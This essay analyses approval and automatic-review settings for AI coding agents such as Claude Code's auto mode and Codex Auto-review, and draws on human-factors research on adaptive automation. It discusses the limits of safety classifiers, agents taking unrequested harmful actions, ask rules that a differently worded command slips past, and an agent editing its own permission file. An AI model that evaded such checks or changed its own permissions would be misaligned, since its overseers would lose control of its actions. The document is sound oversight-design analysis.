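Until August 2026, Claude Code started in manual mode unless the user changed it. Anthropic's figures for June show that many users had moved away from that default. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

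Many of the allow-rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% covered interpreters, which are programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because the agent can write the code that Python runs. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule made it this broad, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half did.

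The other two figures are harder to interpret. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" may have exempted only one harmless command, yet they count towards the 62% the same as someone who turned off every check. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small number of heavy users could account for many of them. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, where an agent can't damage the host computer, but the data don't show how many of these sessions ran in one.

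*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. OpenAI staff presumably know what Python can do, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain this. A narrow rule prevents few approval requests if the agent writes a slightly different command each time, so a user who wants to stop the interruptions ends up writing a broad one.

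### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people's use of Claude Code changed over time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions, where the user stops the agent while it is working, also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

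Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight depends on people being able to intervene when it matters, and argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

The pattern is real, but its cause is less certain. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five a day. The experienced users were therefore unusually heavy users, who may have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that some people may simply have been adjusting a cautious default to their own preference, and that experienced users may take on harder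 tasks, which need more human input.

An increase in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users stop more mistakes. In manual mode, users can stop an action by refusing it, but with auto-approval they have to interrupt, so some of the added interruptions may simply replace refusals. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users also stopped the agent because they already had enough help.

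Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed coding sessions from real users, found instead that Claude Code asked for clarification less often (3.0% to 3.2% of turns) than users interrupted it (3.5% to 5.2%). The results could differ because the users were different or because the researchers counted stops differently. Until the disagreement is resolved, it is doubtful that an agent's own questions can replace approval requests.

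### Automatic review becomes the default

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, still recorded Claude Code as an agent that needed explicit approval to edit files or run commands. That changed in stages during 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic releases auto mode as an optional research preview |
| April | OpenAI adds Auto-review to Codex as an option |
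| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most other Claude apps on those plans will follow the next week |
| By late November | Auto mode is the default on every Claude Code plan, for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor |

The November default applies from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Exceptions include organisations configured for US health-privacy law, whose sessions start in manual mode. People who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

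When Anthropic first released auto mode, it presented the feature as a safer alternative to skipping all checks. *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the classifier could let some risky actions through. By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with an average person clicking through requests. The study with 1,053 testers was its main evidence for that comparison, but the classifier had also changed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on simulated harmful actions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. The share of harmful actions it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

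An example from Trębacz and colleagues shows how much automatic review reduces approval frequency. It describes 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

| Arrangement | Requests that reach the user |
|---|---|
| Sandbox, with the user answering requests | 720 |
| Sandbox, with Auto-review answering requests | 3 |
| Full access | 0 |

The sandbox alone made 9,280 of the requests unnecessary, because those actions stayed within its limits. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI calls these figures illustrative and says the ratios depend on the work and the configuration.

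In a separate test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks work unnecessarily, but it is weak evidence of safety because people approve nearly everything. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its previous default. This figure measures time, so it can't be compared directly with the drop from 720 requests to three that Trębacz and colleagues found.

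Auto mode, the new default, can strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on how the user worked before. Claude Code sets aside users' broadest allow-rules while the mode is on, so a command that used to run under a "python" rule now goes to the classifier. The classifier also checks commands for users who always used bypass mode before. But users who used to read every request carefully lose most chances to do so.

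### What still reaches the user

A user in auto mode still receives some approval requests. The main ones come when:

- an action matches one of the user's ask rules
- the agent first tries to read a file outside the project folder
- a connected tool requires the user's own consent
- the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder
- the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in the session

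Users can write ask rules that always require approval for specific commands. Someone who wants to approve every upload to a shared code repository can write a rule for that command and leave the rest to the classifier. The rule matches the command as written, so an agent that does the same thing with a different command might not trigger it.

In the terminal, a request to delete a critical folder comes with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. In a veto window, by contrast, silence lets the action go ahead. After three unanswered requests of this kind, Claude Code refuses further ones immediately until the user sends a new message.

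The return to manual approval after repeated blocks is often brief. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the blocked action, and users can't change the limits of three and 20 blocks. If no user is available, as in an automated job, Claude Code refuses the action and keeps working. In the original March design, it ended the job instead.

Random classifier errors would rarely trigger this return. At the 0.4% error rate in Anthropic's March test, a session would need about 5,000 actions to produce 20 of them, and three in a row would almost never occur. Repeated blocks are therefore more likely when the agent keeps attempting something the classifier doesn't allow, or when the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic says the cause is usually missing information. If so, many of these approval requests are false alarms,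 which could teach users to approve them without reading.

Auto mode reduces clarifying questions as well as approval requests, because it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask. The agent still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. In February, Anthropic had called stopping to ask clarifying questions an important kind of oversight and urged other developers to train their models to do it.

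### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures rely on a model's grades on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured harm, from a reversible change on the user's own machine (0) through the deletion of rows from a live database (7) to irreversible damage across a company (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Both percentages count harm of at least 7, but the gap remained at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

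Both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Differences in flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers also can't tell how much of the gap could be chance. The difference would be clear with 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, but with 100 it would be about six harmful sessions against two, which could easily be chance.

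The model's grading could also favour auto mode. If the grading model shared the classifier's tendency to infer consent the user never gave, it would count some harm in auto mode as requested by the user and leave it out of the 2.4%. Having people regrade a sample without knowing which mode was used would show whether this happened.

Allow-rules also complicate the comparison. They stay in force in manual mode, and many users had very broad ones. If Anthropic counted these users' sessions as manual, some of the harmful actions may have run without a request for approval. The 6.3% would then reflect both careless approvals and careless rules. It would still fairly represent how people used manual mode, but not what happens when they are asked for approval.

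The comparison gives some support for making automatic review the default for ordinary users. But users chose their own modes, so it can't show that switching a particular user to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

### Whether users still control the frequency

People who like auto mode often describe it as one setting among several. The engineers Vorwerck interviewed change their settings according to what could go wrong:

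- Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out.
- Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand.
- Evan Magnussen, at the health company Garner, has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

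User control should work this way, with more approval requests when a mistake would do more damage. It also resembles what the airline pilots said they wanted. But Anthropic chose these engineers for an article promoting the feature, and they know its settings far better than most people do.

Jeroen Vonk, a developer who had switched to auto mode by choice, points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. In the vehicle experiment, 12 of 29 operators left the dial alone when it started at 30 seconds, even though that meant frequent prompts. Those prompts at least gave them a reason to look for the setting. Auto mode seldom interrupts anyone, so even fewer users may look. The June figures come from before the change of default, so they can't show how many people have gone back to manual approval.

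A change of default can also undermine an organisation's own safeguards. Hightower (2026) warns that a company whose safety procedure says "the developer approves each action" no longer has that safeguard once auto mode is on. Administrators can choose a different default, but they have to notice that the procedure depended on the product's settings.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. In March, he had argued for putting agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules, which are more predictable than an AI model's judgement. The Codex figures partly support this, since the sandbox made most of the possible approval requests unnecessary before the reviewer had to judge any. However, a sandbox doesn't stop actions that are within its limits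 but not what the user wanted, and auto-review doesn't catch them either, because it sees only requests to go beyond those limits.

Users of auto mode can influence the classifier's decisions by describing which systems they trust and adding to the list of actions it should block. They can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", but the limit may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the limit has to hold. These controls all concern which actions may run, so the number of requests that reach the user depends mostly on the classifier's decisions and on limits that Anthropic has fixed.

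A tool that Zhou built at Nuro before auto mode existed left more decisions to people. It sent each action to a small AI model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person. Claude Code's classifier usually refuses a risky action and leaves the agent to find another way. Its users get fewer interruptions but have less say in the cases where their knowledge of the project would be most useful. Zhou's tool depends on people reading the remaining 10% more carefully than they read ordinary requests, and Vorwerck doesn't report whether they did.

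A system can also learn how often to ask from the user's past answers, as *Hedwig* (2026), a research system for coding agents, does. In a test with simulated users, it inferred from one user's 95% approval rate that the user preferred fewer check-ins. It then skipped approval for low-risk plans, but signs of serious risk still triggered a check. If users approve requests without reading them, however, such a system could mistake inattention for trust and ask even less often.

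## Flexibility, predictability and limits on the setting

When an approval setting can change, people may no longer know when the automation will ask for approval. Designers therefore have to balance flexibility, which is the range of settings an operator can choose, against predictability, which is how well the operator, their colleagues and their organisation can tell when the automation will ask.

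A system can be predictable without being safe. An agent that never asks for approval is perfectly predictable, and so is one that asks before every action. A researcher could measure predictability by showing people a list of upcoming actions and counting how often they correctly predict which ones will lead to a request.

The number of possible settings grows quickly when an operator can treat parts of a task differently. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) proposes seven levels of authority that a supervisor could give to automation. They work much like the Sheridan and Verplank scale and range from full authority to none, with intermediate levels such as "inform" (the automation acts and then reports) and "approval".

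Each part of a task can have its own level. In Miller's example of an unmanned aircraft photographing a target, the automation needs approval to get an aircraft into the air, has full authority over the flight to the target, and may only recommend how to take the photograph. A single level for the whole mission would give the operator seven settings. Choosing a level separately for each of four parts gives 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations, and a colleague who takes over has to know which one is in use.

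People who know the work may still want this variety. In *Designing by Degree*, experts assessed three ways of sharing control of an uncrewed naval vessel and judged that a mixture of levels best reflected real operations. Their judgement of the design doesn't show that a crew using such a mixture could predict what the vessel would do.

### Workload, unpredictability and competence

Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off among the operator's workload, how unpredictable the automation is to the operator, and the competence of the whole system, meaning how well the person and the machine together handle the situations they meet. For a given design, competence can increase only if workload or unpredictability also increases.

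The delivery planner from the earlier example shows how this works. Suppose its operator wants the vans to cope with closed roads and late drivers:

- **Check all 40 changes an hour.** The vans cope well and the operator knows where they are going, but has time for little else.
- **Let the planner decide.** The vans cope equally well and the operator has little to do, but can't tell where a van will be in an hour.
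- **Restrict the planner to fixed routes.** The operator has little to do and knows where every van is, but deliveries stop whenever a road closes.

Better technology can ease the trade-off, for instance if the planner makes fewer changes that need checking. With a flexible setting, the trade-off remains, but the operator can choose a different balance at different times. Miller and Parasuraman list the possible benefits as better awareness of the situation, more accurate use of the automation, more balanced workload, greater acceptance and better overall performance.

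Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that if automation is to save any mental work, people usually can't know everything it is doing and why. Delegating therefore always involves some unpredictability, and designers must decide which things the operator can still count on.

The unpredictability in this trade-off concerns what the automation does. A changeable approval setting adds uncertainty about when the automation asks for approval, and so about what it means when it doesn't ask. An operator who knows that every cancelled booking needs approval can conclude from an hour without requests that the planner has cancelled none. If the operator isn't sure of the setting, the planner could have cancelled several in that hour.

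### How people lose track of the setting

The simplest mistake is forgetting to change the setting back after loosening it for a routine job, perhaps because of an interruption. An operator who loosens it once every working day and forgets one time in 20 will leave it loose about once a month.

When operators forget to update the setting, it tends to stay too loose for longer than it stays too strict. If it is too strict, the next unnecessary request reminds the operator to change it, but a setting that is too loose produces no such reminder. Over time, forgetfulness alone will make oversight weaker than the operator intended.

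A setting can also outlast the task it was for. A developer who lets an agent run database commands freely while building a prototype may open a live project the next morning with the same rule still stored. The rule could now allow more serious harm. The developer might know what the setting is and still not think about what it now covers.

At a handover, the new operator may not know what the previous one chose. Suppose a colleague takes over the delivery vans and is 80% sure that changes to bookings need approval. The planner normally makes six such changes an hour, or three in half an hour. If the changes come at random, half an hour without any has about a 5% chance. After half an hour with no requests, the probability that the approval rule is on has therefore fallen from 80% to about 17%:

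(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The silence should worry the colleague. But someone who doesn't know how many changes are normal could easily take it for a quiet shift.

Rules can interact even when each is clear. Suppose one rule requires the planner to ask before cancelling a booking, and another bars it from interrupting the operator between noon and one o'clock. If a booking needs cancelling at 12.30, the planner could ask anyway, wait until one o'clock or cancel without asking, depending on an order of priority that the operator may never have seen. Rules can also interact with modes, as when Claude Code's auto mode sets aside a user's broadest allow-rules.

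### When the system changes by itself

A person has mode confusion when they believe a system is in one mode but it is in another. The risk is greater if the system can change modes on its own.

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, its satellite navigation receiver lost the connection to its antenna and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, which did not account for wind and current. Small letters on the receiver's screen indicated the change, but the officers on successive watches did not notice them for more than a day.

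Several of the problems above occurred together on that voyage. The system had changed its own mode, each watch took over the changed mode from the one before, and everything looked normal because the autopilot kept working. The receiver displayed its status the whole time, so displaying the status is not enough if nobody has a reason to look at it.

A system that reduces its own requests could mislead an operator in a similar way. If it infers that the operator is busy and stops asking about low-risk changes, the operator at first sees only that fewer requests arrive, which also happens when there is little to approve.

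There is good reason to let systems adapt despite this risk. Feigh and colleagues point out that a user's needs can change with the task, the environment and the user's own state, such as fatigue or stress. An overloaded operator may be too busy to change a setting. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that the level of automation can in principle change over time for any function of a system. It also describes the main concern of research on these levels, that people who only monitor automation lose track of the situation and then perform poorly. A change the operator doesn't notice could make that problem worse.

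### Comparisons of fixed and changeable automation

An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to a fixed setting, a setting they control or a setting the system controls, and give them all the same work. Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare only two of these settings or different versions of one.

In the earlier study of warning thresholds, operator control worked almost as well as optimal system control. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that system-controlled adaptive automation generally improved people's performance and their understanding of what the automation was doing, compared with automation that doesn't change. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped them notice failures and recover from them. The systems worked better when they followed rules of etiquette like those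 that human crew members use with one another.

But laboratory results may not carry over to real work. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions of models based on levels of automation and real-life observations. O'Hara and Higgins also found little guidance for people who design or review adaptive systems. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) said that the advantage of adaptive over static automation was well documented, but that little research had been done on people supervising unmanned vehicles.

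#### Choosing a level or having one assigned

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, tested whether people do better when they choose the level of automation. They also tested whether the right level depends on attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and to shift attention between tasks. They screened 303 students with a questionnaire and selected people from the top and bottom quarters of scores.

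Lines flashed up on a screen and tones sounded in earphones, each for either a short or a slightly longer time, and the participants had to say which. A machine that was right 90% of the time helped them. In the first experiment, 36 people could switch whenever they liked between four levels:

- The person decided alone.
- The person answered first, saw the machine's answer and could then change their own.
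- The machine answered, and the person had three seconds to veto it.
- Half the signals followed the second arrangement and half the third.

In the second experiment, 32 other people had no choice. Half of them always answered first, and the other half always had a veto. Thropp and colleagues measured performance with d′, which here shows how well people told the short signals from the long ones. The first figure in this table is an average of the published results for lines and tones, and the last is calculated from the machine's accuracy:

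| Who answered | People | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose their own level | 36 | 1.65 |
| People who always answered first | 16 | 1.77 |
| People who always had a veto | 16 | 2.27 |
| The machine alone | None | About 2.6 |

Thropp and colleagues conclude that people performed better with fixed automation, and suggest that choosing and switching levels took effort, or that people failed to recognise when they needed more help. The figures support a narrower conclusion, because people who chose their level did about as well as those who always answered first. Nearly all the advantage of fixed automation came from the group with a veto, where the machine did most of the work. Choosing may have hurt people mainly because they often chose too little automation.

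The comparison between the two experiments is also weak. Thropp and colleagues didn't assign people to the experiments at random, and they report no statistical test of the difference. The figure for people who chose includes their answers before they saw the machine's, while the figures for the fixed groups include only final answers. When people who chose had to judge lines and tones together, the machine's help raised their d′ for lines from 1.04 to 1.25, though it made no significant difference when they judged only one kind of signal. The disadvantage of choosing was therefore probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

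The last two rows are the most relevant to approval requests. Someone who never used the veto would have scored about 2.6, the same as the machine, but the group with a veto averaged 2.27, so their vetoes seem to have lowered their average score. The machine was better at this task than most people, and a person can improve on such a machine only by knowing when it is wrong.

The evidence on individual differences is mixed. When asked about an imaginary task, people with low attentional control wanted slightly more computer assistance than people with high attentional control (67.5% against 61.5%). In the real tasks, the low-control group spent nearly half its time at the veto level, compared with 29% for the high-control group. But the difference in how the groups divided their time among the levels wasn't statistically significant, so the data don't fully support the paper's statement that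 people with less attentional control preferred more automation. In the second experiment, attentional control had no significant effect on d′, alone or in combination with the assigned level. A designer couldn't safely use a questionnaire on attentional control to choose someone's setting.

#### Asking before the system takes over

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues compared two ways for a system to change the level of automation. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four sessions of a simple cockpit simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched for warning lights, answered radio calls and kept fuel tanks at the right level, all at the same time.

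Software estimated each aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way. An estimate that was too high or too low prompted the system to automate a task or hand one back. In two sessions it did this on its own, and in the other two it suggested automating a task and left the aviator to activate the automation. The researchers also compared two displays, one of which gave the aviators more context about the automation's state and reasons.

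Aviators understood the situation better when the system left the decision to them (p < 0.001). Their workload didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements (p = 0.205), although they had extra decisions to make. With 24 people, a small increase could have gone undetected. Still, this is useful evidence that a system can propose a change of level without greatly increasing the operator's workload.

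Vogl and colleagues also conclude that being asked improved trust. The overall test supports a difference (p = 0.002), but it is less clear that the difference was in trust. The aviators' own ratings of the automation didn't differ significantly. Of the seven measures the researchers tested separately, only the time aviators spent looking at the fuel task while it was automated differed significantly (p = 0.049). They looked at it less when they had agreed to hand it over, which could mean that their trust was well placed or that they had stopped checking.

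Contrary to what the researchers expected, the version of the display with more context raised workload (p = 0.002) and reduced the aviators' awareness of the situation (p = 0.005). It didn't significantly increase trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving such explanations in training or on demand instead of all the time.

This experiment had no group with fixed automation and none in which aviators could start a change themselves. It supports asking operators before the system changes a setting, but doesn't show that a system should be the one to propose the change.

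#### Handing the schedule to a robot

People don't always want to keep control. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, had participants assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Team members had to fetch kits of parts, inspect them and build them. The robot could only fetch. The researchers varied who decided which team member did each task:

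- **Manual:** the participant assigned every task.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the participant chose their own tasks, and the robot assigned the rest.
- **Autonomous:** the robot assigned every task.

The robot always decided the order of the tasks. Participants preferred to give it complete control over who did what as well (p < 0.001), although the researchers had expected them to like the semi-autonomous arrangement best and the autonomous one least. When participants had more authority, the team worked together less smoothly (p < 0.02) and they were less keen to work with the robot again (p < 0.001). The robot was also better at assigning the work. Participants tended to give themselves too much, more so than people in teams without a robot.

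The airline pilots, by contrast, strongly preferred automation that needed their consent. They were thinking about control of an aircraft, whereas assigning Lego tasks under time constraints is a chore, and a poor assignment wastes a few minutes. Even the pilots cared less about consent when the task was less critical.

None of Gombolay and colleagues' three arrangements had the robot propose a schedule for the participant to approve. The result therefore shows that people may happily give up the work of planning, but it doesn't show that they would give up the right to refuse a plan. Workers who do the same job for years may also value a say in their tasks more than laboratory volunteers do.

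### Six limits on the setting

A designer can make some of the system's behaviour certain and still leave operators much of their freedom. Each limit in this table makes a different part of that behaviour easier to predict. The limits' benefits and drawbacks are mostly inferred, because none of the vehicle, alarm or coding-agent experiments isolated the effect of any single limit.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
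|---|---|---|---|
| **Bounded range** | Extreme settings that someone forgets or inherits | Unusual work may need a setting outside the range | In use on the vehicle dial, but nobody varied the bounds |
| **Floor for irreversible actions** | Serious harm under any wrong setting | Some requests that nobody can turn off | In use, and people still approve wrongly |
| **Expiry, or one setting per task** | A setting that outlasts its purpose | Operators have to set it again | A proposal |
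| **Constant display of the setting** | Forgetting, handovers and changes by the system | Space and attention | Tested only in a richer form, which raised workload |
| **Log of what ran unasked** | Silence that could mean anything | Someone has to read it | A proposal, close to Miller's "inform" level |
| **Administrator lock** | Settings that break an organisation's rules | Operators can't use what they know | In use, but not tested |

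#### Bounds and floors

Shneiderman warns against both excessive human control and excessive computer control, which supports excluding both ends of the range of settings. A limit also helps people who don't know the current setting. If the longest interval is six minutes, a colleague who takes over the vehicle console knows that a prompt about any better schedule will come within about six minutes. With the actual dial, the colleague couldn't count on this, because operators could also turn the prompts off.

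A limit on the setting can be wrong for some of the work. An operator whose planner makes only trivial changes may find even the longest allowed interval between prompts too short and start ignoring every prompt. The setting would then be within its limits, but the operator would not be overseeing the changes.

With a floor, the automation always asks for approval before the most important actions, such as firing a weapon or deleting a customer database, even if the operator has forgotten the setting or inherited it from someone else. This may be the most useful kind of predictability for people who supervise several systems, because they need to remember only one rule.

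A floor guarantees that the automation asks for approval, but operators can still answer wrongly. In the experiment with adjustable goals, three operators destroyed targets against their orders even though every launch needed their approval. A floor that covers too many actions could make such mistakes more likely, because operators would see requests so often that they stopped reading them.

The designer must also decide whether a limit applies to each action or to the total. Miller gives the example of a subordinate who needs approval for any decision over $100. An automated buyer under that rule could make 50 purchases of $99 each and spend $4,950 without asking. A limit on the total would prevent this, but then any purchase, however small, could trigger a request, and the operator would find it harder to predict which one would.

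Changing the setting should always require approval, as Microsoft learned with the User Account Control slider in Windows 7. Otherwise, software could lower the setting without the operator's consent. An AI agent that can edit its own permission file poses the same problem.

#### Settings that expire

An operator could loosen the setting for one job, after which it would return to its stricter value. This removes the risk that the operator forgets to change it back, and the next operator starts with a known setting. If each change takes five seconds, someone who does ten jobs a day spends less than a minute a day changing the setting.

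It is better for a setting to expire when a task ends than after a fixed time, such as an hour. With a time limit, an agent may stop halfway through a long job to request approval for something it did without asking five minutes earlier. The operator, expecting no requests, may have left the desk. The expiry would then be another change that the system makes by itself. But if expiry depends on the task, the designer has to decide when a task is over, which is difficult if a user keeps giving an agent new instructions in the same session.

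Expiry should also apply only to looser settings. If a stricter setting expired, the system would go back to asking less often, and the operator would get no sign of it.

#### Displays and logs

The two cases above show how displaying the current setting can fail as a remedy for mode confusion. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* overlooked a small indicator for more than a day, and the aviators' more detailed display added to their workload. A short, permanent label, such as "asks before bookings", with the reasons available on demand, is a sensible compromise. These studies didn't test such a label, so this recommendation is an inference from the two failures. When the system changes the setting, it should announce the change as well as update the label. Vogl and colleagues' results suggest that it should also ask the operator to agree first.

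The wording of the label also matters, because a colleague taking over at a handover needs to know which actions will run without a request for approval. A name such as "auto" or "level 3" identifies the current setting, but people still have to remember what it means.

A log of the actions that ran without approval lets an operator, a colleague or an organisation find out afterwards what the agent did during an hour when it made no requests. Reading the log takes less time than answering requests. If an agent runs 36 actions without asking in each of ten jobs, the log has 360 entries. At five seconds each, reading them takes half an hour. Answering 360 requests at 20 seconds each would take two hours, and the agent would have to wait each time.

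But the log comes too late for actions that can't be undone, so it can supplement a floor but not replace it. People also lose attention when reading a log, as they do with frequent requests. Someone who approves nearly everything unread is unlikely to read 360 lines about past actions. Sorting the entries by how hard the actions are to reverse would help, as would listing first the actions that a stricter setting would have stopped.

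#### Administrator locks

The other limits help an operator keep track of a setting, but an organisation may also need to know what settings its staff use. A company whose safety procedure relies on a person approving every release can't leave that approval to each developer's preferences. An administrator can lock all or part of a setting so that operators can't change it. Locks also deal with cases where fewer approval requests would save the operator time but someone else would bear the risk.

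Locks, unlike flexible settings, can't adjust to things the administrator doesn't know, such as how busy an operator is today or which database holds the only copy of something. A lock that is too strict for ordinary work also gives people a reason to get around it, for example by using a different tool that the organisation can't monitor. The organisation would then have less oversight, even though its records could look more orderly.

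An administrator can reduce this drawback by locking only the minimum level of approval. For example, the lock could require approval for releases and let developers add other approval requests, but not remove that one. Operators could then still be more careful than the organisation requires, and the organisation could still predict the minimum number of requests it will receive.
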